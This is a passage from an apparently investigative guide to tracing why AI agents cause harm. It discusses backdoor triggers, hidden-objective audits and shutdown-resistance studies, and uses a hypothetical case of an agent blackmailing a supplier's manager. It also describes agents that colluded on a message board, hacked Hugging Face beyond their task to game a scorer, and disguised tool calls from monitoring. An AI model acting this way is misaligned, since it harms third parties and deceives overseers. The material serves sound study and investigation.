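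These figures overstate how well the methods would work in a real investigation, because Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger among the candidates, and an investigator wouldn't know to include it. Three methods that built candidates from scratch never found the real trigger, and produced strings that worked as general jailbreaks. Some models were also so easy to jailbreak that almost anything looked like a trigger. In one, 97% of the random fragments produced the unwanted result.

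To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked inside the model. They calculated a quantity σ that measures how strongly the input and the weights together affect the model's refusal signal (or the equivalent signal for another behaviour). It is high when the model refuses in the usual way and falls when something bypasses that mechanism. For each candidate *c* they compared

ρ(*c*) = σ(prompt with *c*) / σ(prompt without *c*)

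Most jailbreak strings had a ρ above 0.80, while nearly all the planted triggers fell below it. So a candidate that often produces the bad behaviour and has a low ρ deserves priority.

One of their backdoors made the model write negatively about a particular person whenever that person came up, with no trigger phrase. Someone who didn't already suspect who the target was wouldn't find this with a list of random words.

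Other methods that need the weights can supply partial evidence. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases such as "you are now deployed" when applied to a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but an investigator would have known from them what sort of trigger to try.

It may also be possible to detect an active backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers that predicted from a model's internal activity when experimental sleeper agents would misbehave. Their AUROC, a measure of how well a test separates two groups (50% is chance), was above 99%. An investigator with the weights could rerun the input from Tuesday night and apply such a classifier, though nobody knows whether it would work as well on a backdoor that wasn't created for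 an experiment.

An internal signal that accompanies the trigger may not cause the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) planted triggers that made models switch from English to French or German. Some internal features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Removing some other features suppressed the switch, which is much better evidence of a cause.

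### Audits for hidden objectives

A maker could also give a model a hidden purpose, such as favouring one company or politician, that affects many different conversations. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a blind exercise in which one side trained models with hidden objectives and auditing teams with different levels of access tried to find them. Lamerton and Roger (2026) write in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that the exercise showed that methods that analyse a model's internal activity can recover a hidden objective, while asking the model directly succeeded 0% of the time under realistic conditions.

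Access to the internals doesn't always help this much. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model repeatedly, ending each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. When the agent used only ordinary chat, its guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with its best tool, which used a second model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue. None of the tools that read or changed the model's internals did as well overall.

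Part of the reason was that the AI investigator sometimes got the right evidence from a tool and failed to use it. A person might do better. Success also depended on how the models had learned their behaviours. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour, but the tool helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations. All 56 models had a behaviour to find, so these results don't show how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

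Lamerton and Roger made the hidden behaviour much narrower. Their models encouraged users to take extreme action, such as sabotage or political violence, but only when a user already held extreme views and the action would help one particular politician. In suitable test conversations, the models did this about 70% of the time. Auditors who could only send questions and read answers tried five techniques to find the behaviour. They found nothing until they were told which politician the model favoured, and even then none of the techniques succeeded more than 17% of the time.

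When auditors knew both the politician and the conditions, an unmodified version of the smallest model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of 20 audits, compared with 40% for the version that had the loyalty. An investigator who tested only the suspect model could easily have concluded that an unmodified model had been altered. If the furniture maker's investigator suspects that the model favours a rival hinge supplier, they should run the same tests with several other suppliers' names and on the original model.

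### DeepSeek-R1 and the step from behaviour to intent

Even when a model reliably behaves worse in certain conditions, its maker may not have wanted that. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 fifty programming tasks with 121 variations of the system prompt, and ran each combination five times. The variations added details that were irrelevant to the tasks, such as that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

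Another language model rated the security of all 30,250 answers. On a sample of 85 that a person had also rated, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. The share of DeepSeek-R1's answers that were vulnerable rose from 19% with no words added to the prompt to 27.2% when the added words placed the control system in Tibet.

Each variation produced 250 answers, so these rates correspond to about 48 and 68 vulnerable programs. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 3% of comparisons, and CrowdStrike tested more than a hundred variations, so this gap could be due to chance. The overall pattern is more persuasive, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code.

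It is also hard to tell from these rates whether the added words made a particular program vulnerable. If the added words never make code safer, they account for about 30% of the vulnerable programs in the Tibet condition, and the other 70% would have been vulnerable without them.

In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some cases, the model planned the program in detail in its reasoning, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, so an outside filter can't explain these refusals, though it can explain the ones CSET described.

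CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to tell why the code got worse. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model learned negative associations with certain words, which then affected its programming. That would be a case of emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike didn't test this explanation. Testing it would require DeepSeek's training data or a similar model without the political training.

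Press coverage made the result sound more deliberate. CrowdStrike had used the phrase "intrinsic kill switch" for the sudden refusals. *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* (Bushell-Embling, 2025) uses the term in its headline and opens with the insecure code. Someone who read only the headline might think DeepSeek had built in a way to sabotage its users.

A precise trigger is better evidence of intent. A model that Lamerton and Roger trained only on examples of the loyalty they wanted also acted for the wrong politician in 19 of 100 test conversations. A model of the same size that was also trained on examples of when not to act did so in none. So if the furniture maker's model threatens one supplier's customers but treats customers of very similar suppliers normally, somebody may have trained it to make that distinction.

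A behaviour with an imprecise trigger may still have been planted deliberately. Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor meant to respond to references to Joe Biden, but it also responded to references to Donald Trump and Barack Obama. DeepSeek-R1's modest change across several related topics is consistent with a side effect of training, but clumsy sabotage could look similar.

The training data would be more informative. Lamerton and Roger took random samples of 100 training conversations and had a language model rate how concerning each conversation was. When one conversation in eight was harmful, five of the seven with the highest rating came from the harmful set. When only about one in 32 was harmful, one of the three with the highest rating came from that set. Harmful examples don't show who added them or why, so the investigator also needs the instructions given to whoever assembled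 the data.

The investigator should also compare the furniture maker's model file with the published one, to check whether the model's original developer is the right suspect. If the files differ, someone who repackaged or fine-tuned the model could have added the backdoor later.

### What to do with different kinds of access

| Access | Checks worth doing | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
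| **Weights** | Compare the file with the published version; run malware and trigger scanners; examine the model's internal activity on that night's input | Triggers that scanners miss; who planted a backdoor and why |
| **Queries only** | Replay the original input; vary dates, names and unusual phrases; run the same tests on other models | Triggers nobody tried; whether the provider has changed the model since |
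| **Neither** | Examine transcripts and tool calls; look for similar incidents among other users of the model; ask the provider to run tests | Whether the weights contributed at all |

The malware scan matters because a tampered model file can run malicious code as soon as somebody loads it. In that case, a program on the furniture maker's computer might have sent the email without the model writing anything.

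An investigator who can only query the model has too many possible triggers to test them all. A vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10 billion two-fragment sequences, and a trigger can also be a date, a topic or a writing style. It makes sense to start with things that were present on the night but absent from harmless sessions, such as the supplier's name or a phrase in the manager's refusal.

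A clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor by an amount that depends on which backdoors the scanner can find. Suppose the investigator puts that probability at 20% before the scan. If the scanner catches 88% of the backdoors the model could plausibly have, a clean result lowers the probability to about 3%. If the scanner never catches half of those backdoors and catches 88% of the rest, the probability falls only to about 12%.

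## Rerunning the episode with one thing changed at a time

By this stage the furniture maker's investigator may suspect several causes: a persona file that describes a tough negotiator, a memory note about difficult suppliers, and a model that passed a backdoor scan but whose maker the investigator doesn't fully trust. The records show that all three were in place on Tuesday night, but not whether the agent would still have threatened the sales manager if one of them had been different. To find out, the investigator has to rerun the episode many times, changing one thing at a time.

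### Setting up the reruns

1. **Restore the state before the harmful step.** This means the system prompt, the persona and memory files, the conversation up to that point, and the model with its settings. In OpenClaw, Gruber and Hilgert also found an index that the agent uses to search its notes by meaning. If the investigator restores the notes but not the index, the agent may retrieve different ones.
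2. **Replace live tools with simulated ones.** A simulated mailbox shows the agent the same emails as on Tuesday and accepts its replies without delivering them. If the agent searches for something it didn't look up that night, the simulation needs a plausible answer, perhaps from an archived copy of the web page.
3. **Define the harmful action in advance.** For example, a run counts as harmful if the agent tries to send an email that threatens to reveal private information unless somebody pays. Whoever grades the emails shouldn't know which version of the episode produced them.
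4. **Run the restored episode many times** to establish how often the threat occurs.
5. **Change one factor**, such as the user message, system prompt, memory, tool output or model. Run the new version equally often and compare the rates. It helps to mix the versions in random order, so that an update by the provider halfway through affects all of them.

Restoring the state is often the hardest step. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restored it for coding agents that had failed at a task. They repeated each recorded command in a fresh copy of the agent's environment and compared the result with the record, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps. They discarded any run with other differences. Only 70 of 94 runs (74%) passed, because some programs print different values every time. They then let the agent continue from various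 points, giving it only the recorded conversation. The study needed 15,576 continuations for 47 failed runs.

Their purpose was to find the step at which the agent lost its chance of success. The same method can find the step at which a threat became likely. These figures are invented:

| State from which the agent continues | Threats in 60 runs |
|---|---|
| Start of the session | 18 |
| Just after it read the manager's refusal | 19 |
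| Just after its reasoning first mentioned her sick leave | 51 |
| Just after it drafted the first sentence of the email | 59 |

The investigator should test the persona file by rerunning the session from the start, because the persona influenced everything the agent wrote. The threat became likely when the agent thought of using the sick leave, but by then the plan was already in the conversation. If the reruns start there, the agent might still make 49 threats with a neutral persona, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the persona made no difference.

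### What 60 runs can establish

Suppose the investigator runs three versions from the start of the session, 60 times each, with these invented results:

| What the investigator changed | Threats | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 of 60 | 30% | 20% to 43% |
| Neutral persona file | 3 of 60 | 5% | 2% to 14% |
| Different model | 16 of 60 | 27% | 17% to 39% |

The interval gives the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Shen and colleagues used a standard formula for it, the Wilson interval, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

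[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The persona file clearly matters. If it made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as 18 against 3 only about once in 2,000 comparisons. The size of the effect is less certain and could be anything from about 12 to 38 percentage points. If the original persona never prevents a threat, about five in six of the threats in the restored version wouldn't have occurred with the neutral file. The original persona was therefore probably a but-for cause of Tuesday's email.

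The neutral file should be about as long as the original SOUL.md and contain the same facts. If the investigator removed both the tough character and a mention that the firm was close to bankruptcy, either change could explain the drop. They can restore the removed lines in groups to find out which ones matter.

Swapping the model made little difference to the number of threats. Even if both models had the same true rate, a gap of at least two threats would occur about 76% of the time. This doesn't prove that the models are equally likely to make threats, because the replacement's true rate could be anywhere from 19 points lower than the original's to 13 points higher. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 20%, the investigator would need about 290 runs with each model.

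Still, the result shows that the threat doesn't require the original model's weights. If the replacement is an unmodified model from another company, the result also counts against a jailbroken fine-tune or a malicious model as the explanation. The investigator should then read the persona file. If it includes instructions to make threats, the explanation is the system prompt. If it only describes a tough negotiator, the best label is unprompted action, with a note that the persona made the threat about six times as likely.

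An investigator who tests many factors will sometimes find an effect that isn't there. With five factors that make no difference, and a threshold that wrongly flags each one 5% of the time, there is a 23% chance of at least one false finding. The investigator can solve this by repeating any striking comparison with new runs.

### Causes that work only together

The investigator could also remove the memory note about difficult suppliers, with and without the original persona. These results are invented too:

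| | With the memory note | Without the memory note |
|---|---|---|
| **Original persona** | 18 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| **Neutral persona** | 3 of 60 | 1 of 60 |

The persona and the note together produce 18 threats, but each alone produces hardly more than when both are absent. The persona adds 15 threats when the note is present and only one when it is absent. The difference between these effects, 14 in 60 or about 23 percentage points, measures how much each factor's effect depends on the other.

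Someone who started with a clean installation and added one factor at a time would get 2 threats with the persona and 3 with the note, compared with 1 with neither, and would probably conclude that both are harmless. Outsiders can easily make this mistake after an incident. If the operator publishes only the persona file, a sceptic can load it into a new agent, get 60 polite emails and conclude that the file couldn't have been responsible.

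Removing one factor at a time from the full restored episode avoids the problem here, since the threats drop from 18 to 3 or 2. But like context attribution, this method can miss causes that duplicate each other, such as a persona and a hostile message from the clerk that would each produce 18 threats alone.

It is therefore worth running one version in which every suspected factor is neutral. If the threats disappear in that version but no single change removes them, the investigator should test the factors in pairs. Five factors make ten pairs, which takes 600 runs at 60 per pair. Testing all 32 combinations would take 1,920 runs.

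### What zero means

Companies sometimes respond to an incident by saying that they couldn't reproduce it. How much that means depends mainly on how often they tried. If the true rate of harmful runs is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If none of *n* runs is harmful, the highest true rate of harmful runs still reasonably compatible with that result is about 3/*n*. At that rate, the chance of seeing no harmful runs is 5%. So 0 harmful runs in 60 still allows a true rate of about 5%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs.

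If the furniture maker's agent makes a threat once in 1,000 episodes, there is about a 94% chance that 60 reruns will all be clean. At that rate, an agent handling 500 disputes a month would still threaten someone about every two months. Investigators should also expect to see rare behaviour, because they are called in only after a threat, however unusual it was for the agent to make one.

Zero harmful runs can still disprove a claim that the harm is frequent. If the operator says the persona file makes the agent threaten people 30% of the time, 60 runs without a threat practically rule that out, unless the investigator failed to restore something important from the original episode.

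Starting reruns later in the episode can help locate a rare event. Suppose the agent makes a threat in none of 60 runs from the start of the session, but in 20 of 60 runs from the moment it opened the old email about sick leave. The agent evidently can make the threat once it has read that email, so the rare part may be the decision to open it, and the investigator can look for what prompted that decision. Investigators who report that they could not reproduce an incident should therefore state where the reruns started and how many there were.

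### Shutdown resistance: a misread instruction or a motive?

Reruns can also help explain why a model did something. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), the research organisation Palisade tested whether models would act to prevent a shutdown. The models were solving maths problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. Some sabotaged the shutdown script and carried on. This could be a sign of a survival drive, or the models may have thought that finishing their task took priority.

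In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tested these explanations with a similar setup. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and noticed that when it failed to comply despite an advance warning, it wrote about needing to finish its task or save its progress. So they changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times:

| Version | Gemini complied |
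|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown may come and that Gemini must allow it | 84% |
| Clarification that allowing the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same clarification, plus a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini and that Gemini will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after Gemini has finished the task | 100% |

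OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, though they didn't rule out a mild preference for survival. By the 3/*n* rule, 1,000 runs without resistance are still consistent with a true resistance rate of up to about 0.3%.

Google DeepMind counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, including attempts to submit the answers early, so the 7% doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two teams' rates aren't directly comparable.

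The clarified version also changed two things at once. It gave the shutdown precedence, and it instructed Gemini to keep requesting the next problem because Gemini had sometimes mistaken doing nothing for compliance. We can't tell how much each change contributed to the rise from 84% to 100%. Both corrected a misunderstanding, so this uncertainty hardly affects the argument about survival, but an operator deciding which sentence to add to a prompt would need to test them separately.

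One commenter argued that the study had missed the main concern. They said a model with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't finish a task once it is switched off, and it may still reason this way even if an explicit instruction overrides that reasoning. The researchers replied that resisting shutdown to finish an assigned task differs from wanting to survive in general, and that this experiment was no longer evidence of the latter. They were also less worried about goals that a user can control with a clear instruction. The distinction mattered less to the commenter, because a model could work out in every new session that staying on would help with its task.

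Another commenter thought the original warning was clear enough, arguing that you wouldn't hide your pen during a maths quiz if someone had told you to let them take it. The researchers compared the situation to an escape room, where a player might think an announcement that the game is about to end is part of the puzzle. Gemini's reasoning supports this comparison. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning, and 89% of those with one, it included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

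Palisade's follow-up, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models and also found that the wording mattered. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow a shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, one of Palisade's prompts said that allowing the shutdown took priority "over literally any other instruction". This mostly reduced resistance, but Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade concluded that ambiguity and a survival drive couldn't fully explain the resistance.

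Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own setup and found them less effective than its own prompts. So part of the disagreement comes from their wording. But the study didn't test Grok 4, and a finding that Gemini had misread its instructions doesn't explain why Grok resisted.

*Thought Branches* (2025) repeatedly regenerated parts of models' reasoning in scenarios where the models blackmail someone, to see which statements came back and whether the final decision changed. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail, so they looked more like justifications after the fact than causes. An investigator who finds "I must protect myself" in an agent's reasoning before a threat therefore shouldn't assume that this was its motive.

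The furniture maker's investigator could add an instruction never to threaten anyone, even if the firm loses the refund. If the threats stopped, the investigator would know that the agent obeys a clear ban, but not why it made threats without one. It would be more informative to remove the conflict by rerunning the episode with the €18,400 refund already paid. If the agent still sends a threat, recovering the money isn't the reason.

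### How well automated tools find the responsible step

Reruns take a lot of compute, so software that could find the faulty step by reading a transcript would be useful. Since 2025, researchers have tested this on Who&When, a benchmark of logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. In the paper that introduced the benchmark, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), the best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time.

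Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The table also includes results from *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a tool to recognise the responsible step from a language model's internal activity.

| Test | Tool | Found the responsible step |
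|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short logs (9 steps on average) | Five models from 2026 | 43% to 52% |
| Who&When, short logs | *ReCast* | 45% |
| Who&When, long logs (29 steps on average) | Five models from 2026 | 25% to 39% |
| Who&When, long logs | *ReCast* | 33% |
| Who&When Pro, text tasks | Random guess | 26% |
| Who&When Pro, text tasks | GPT-5.6 Luna, reading the whole log at once | 33% |
| Who&When Pro, text tasks | GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | 64% |
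| Who&When Pro, text tasks | *ReCast* | 91% |

Zheng and colleagues probably tested these models on only 28 long logs, because their figures for long logs are all multiples of 1/28. Scores of 25% and 39% would then mean 7 and 11 logs, a difference too small to rank the models.

The 91% comes from an easier kind of test. *Who&When Pro* (2026) created its 12,326 failures artificially, by replaying the beginning of a successful run and then inserting an error. This makes the correct answer certain, but *ReCast* had also trained on other failures from the same benchmark. On the naturally occurring failures in Who&When, *ReCast* was right less than half the time. An investigator should give more weight to those results, because the furniture maker's logs won't contain an artificially inserted error.

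Long logs are another problem. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 50 failed runs for *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*. The median run was 286,000 word fragments long, far longer than the logs in Who&When. Models tended to name a plausible cause before they had read all the relevant evidence. When the researchers repeatedly told Claude Opus 4.8 to challenge its answer and look for evidence it hadn't yet examined, its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false findings and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.471 to 0.608. Simply asking it to reconsider raised the score only to 0.479.

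Telling the model to search further didn't always help. Asking GPT-5.5 to reconsider worked just as well. On the short Who&When logs, further searching lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.516 to 0.437, apparently because it had little left to read and the pressure made it abandon correct answers. An investigator should therefore ask for a wider search when the tool has read only part of a log, and stop pressing once it has read everything.

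Finding which component caused a failure can be easier than finding which step did. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested whether a tool could tell an agent's mistake from a defect in the programming task it was given. The best version, which could run code and tests, agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.833 against 0.929, where 1 is perfect agreement). Weaker models too often attributed the agent's mistakes to the task. Telling these two causes apart is much simpler than distinguishing between a persona file, a planted note and a faulty model.

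A deeper problem with these accuracy figures is that the correct answers usually come from people's judgments about a log. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can reasonably have more than one attribution, and collects several experts' judgments instead of a single correct answer. Shen and colleagues compared judgments with reruns. They asked four leading models for the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs. The models named a step in 162 of their 188 answers and reported no mistake in the other 26. At 66% of the named steps, the agent's measured chance of success didn't drop. The models named the step with the largest drop in only 7 of the 188 answers.

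Some of this may be noise, since Shen and colleagues checked many of the steps with only 16 runs before and 16 after. With so few runs, a real drop of ten percentage points in a success rate near 50% would appear as no drop about a third of the time. Noise can't explain why so few answers identified the step with the largest drop. A human annotator who marked a subset of the runs had similar trouble, since the success rate didn't drop at 5 of the 10 steps checked. The newest models also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded.

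All these tests concern agents that failed at a task rather than harmed someone, so the tools' accuracy on a threat could be higher or lower. For now, an investigator can use a tool's answer to decide where to start the reruns, but shouldn't present it as the cause.

### What reruns can't restore

The provider may have withdrawn the model by the time the investigation starts. Rerunning the episode on its successor changes the model, so if the harmful action doesn't recur, that may only mean the provider fixed the problem. This is a good reason to run the baseline early, even before examining the other evidence. Open-weight models are easier to rerun because the investigator can keep a copy.

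Some of what the model read may not have been saved, since OpenClaw doesn't store the full input. If nobody knows whether a particular memory note was in the original prompt, the investigator can run the episode with and without it. If the agent makes about 18 threats in 60 runs either way, the gap in the records doesn't matter much. If it makes 18 one way and 2 the other, the answer depends on whether the note was in the prompt, and more runs can't establish that. Hidden reasoning creates a similar gap. Raj and colleagues point out that the real cause of a failure can lie in reasoning that the provider never disclosed.

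The agent may also behave differently because it suspects a test. A simulated mailbox with six emails, all about the same supplier, doesn't look real. Investigators should make the simulation as realistic as they can and read the agent's reasoning for signs of suspicion. Suppose the agent mentions a possible test in 20 of the 60 baseline runs, and makes a threat in 2 of those and in 16 of the other 40. The rate is 10% when it voices suspicion and 40% when it doesn't, so the overall rate of 30% may underestimate how likely a threat was on a night when the agent had no reason to suspect a test. This comparison is weaker evidence than deliberately changing one thing, because whatever made the agent suspicious in some runs could also have made it more cautious. The agent can also suspect a test without mentioning it.

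## When an unmodified model acts without being asked

Suppose the furniture maker's investigator has found no suspicious login to the mailbox, no request in the clerk's messages, no planted text, nothing in SOUL.md that calls for threats, and a model file identical to the published one. These checks make unprompted action seem the most likely of the seven explanations, but they don't fully rule out the other six. If the investigator still gives each of those six a 5% chance, they add up to 30%, which leaves at most 70% for unprompted action. To become more confident, the investigator needs direct evidence for it.

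### Evidence for an unprompted action

The investigator needs a complete record of what the model read and did, proof of which model ran, and a traceable path from the assigned task to the harmful step. In the furniture maker's case, the path might look like this:

1. The clerk asks the agent to settle the dispute over the hinges.
2. The agent asks the sales manager for a refund, and she refuses.
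3. In its reasoning, the agent notes that polite requests have failed and that it needs leverage.
4. It searches the mailbox for her name and opens the old email about her sick leave.
5. It drafts the threat and sends it.

Each step follows from the one before, and nobody suggested looking for leverage. If the transcript jumped from the refusal to a finished threat, part of it might be missing. The search in step 4 is especially useful because the mail service may have its own record of it, which the investigator could check without relying on the agent's reasoning.

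Reruns can add strong support. If the verified model makes the threat again from a restored state that contains no request for one, a hidden human can't be responsible for the new threat. A planted note that the investigator overlooked could still have prompted it, because the note would be part of the restored state.

### Misreading, overreach and goals nobody set

Unprompted actions differ in how they relate to the assigned task, and the difference affects the remedy.

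| Kind | Example | What the records would contain | Rerun that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misread instruction** | The clerk wrote "show her what we have on file", meaning the delivery notes, and the agent used the sick leave | Steps that make sense under a plausible wrong reading | Use clearer wording; the threats should stop |
| **Overreach** | The clerk asked for the refund, and the agent used a threat to get it | Steps that serve the refund, perhaps with a remark that they go too far | Have the supplier pay first; the threats should stop |
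| **Goal nobody set** | The agent tries to hurt the manager although this won't help recover the money | Steps that don't serve the task, or that put it at risk | Have the supplier pay first; the threats continue |

Google DeepMind's shutdown study is an example of the first kind, since clearer instructions removed the behaviour. Clearer instructions can also stop overreach, so their success alone doesn't distinguish the first two kinds. Checking whether the agent noticed the limit helps. An agent that writes that a step is outside its task and then takes it probably hasn't misread the task.

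### How two companies found the same intruder

Hugging Face announced the July 2026 intrusion on 16 July, before anyone knew where it came from. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack. It didn't know which model the agents used, but suggested "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". It referred to "the attacker" throughout and reported the incident to law enforcement.

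This was a reasonable guess. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events, but they showed only what the agents did on its systems, not what anyone had asked them to do.

According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, but nothing yet connected the activity to Hugging Face.

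On 20 July, the two companies compared their evidence:

- OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside account that its agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because of the intrusion.
- Hugging Face had come across the same outside account in its own investigation.
- It had also found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers.

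Two unrelated intruders could have obtained the same credentials, so the first match showed only that a connection was possible. The other two matches would be very hard to explain as coincidence. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. Neither company could have made the connection from its own logs, so investigators have good reason to exchange account names, server names and stolen credentials with other affected parties early.

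### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on their six days at the company in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which researches AI safety.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves success. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found an improvised message board and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

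Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. The 700 agents were at most about 3.5% of all the agents that OpenAI started. The higher figure is a better measure of what agents did once they had the opportunity, since most of the others may never have found the board.

The public account of the motive changed over the following weeks. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the models had been trying to get test solutions. Hugging Face similarly concluded that, from the agent's point of view, the intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board. But the agents believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, and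 they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's version of the test didn't have that check. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* called the new explanation the latest change in the story. The change matters for prevention because protecting the answers better would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

The agents' reasoning is evidence against Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models might not have considered their work cheating. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent's reasoning includes the sentence "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF." Wijk and colleagues likewise concluded that the agents realised the attack was out of scope. The agents joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to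 help their peers.

Most of this looks like overreach, but some agents also took steps that could not help with their own tasks. They volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, so that other agents could learn from the result. Either helping the group had become a goal in itself for these agents, or they had mistaken their peers' requests for legitimate instructions.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. The agent that noted that Hugging Face was outside its task paused, but then another agent sent it the message "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated this as authorisation and continued. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that 9 had received work directly or indirectly from a single coordinating agent.

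An investigator who examined only one of these agents might call this prompt injection, because outside text had changed its plan. The investigator would have to trace the messages back to learn that the coordinator was itself an agent with an ExploitGym task, and that the first message on the main board came from an agent asking for help with an impossible task. OpenAI says no human directed the attack. Unprompted action is therefore the right label for the incident as a whole, even though many agents were following another agent's request.

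### Whether the models were unmodified

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. Switching off a filter doesn't change a model's weights, so this alone doesn't make either model a jailbroken fine-tune.

The internal model is harder to classify. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Wijk and colleagues understood that it was not a "helpful-only" model, one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and that nobody had built it to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. OpenAI removed some details of the model's training from their report, and outsiders can't test the model because the company has restricted access to it.

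Training may still have contributed by accident. OpenAI found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code, became more common during a training run that contributed to this model, and that the training then reinforced it. Nobody seems to have wanted a model that breaks into other companies, so this one doesn't fit the definition of a malicious model. It would be accurate to call the incident unprompted action by a research model with reduced safeguards, and to note that its training had rewarded similar behaviour.

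### How complete the evidence was

Few investigators will have records this good. Wijk and colleagues knew the tasks and the models, and had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning instead of summaries. To check whether any agents were missing from the transcripts, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that posted each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the board's activity.

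However, in at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), agents had disguised a tool call so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. The researchers found only small, obvious tests of this, but they couldn't rule out better disguises. An investigator who suspects this needs records that the agent can't tamper with.

Most transcripts were too long to read, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it was one of the two models under investigation. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about, and in one case its summary did not make clear that the agent's action was malicious and deceptive.

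The researchers also couldn't query the internal model, so they couldn't rerun the episode on it. OpenAI had ruled questions about the model's training out of scope. The finding that nobody asked for the attack is still well supported by the assigned tasks and hundreds of transcripts. The account of the motive is less certain because it depends much more on what the agents wrote in their reasoning.

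### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

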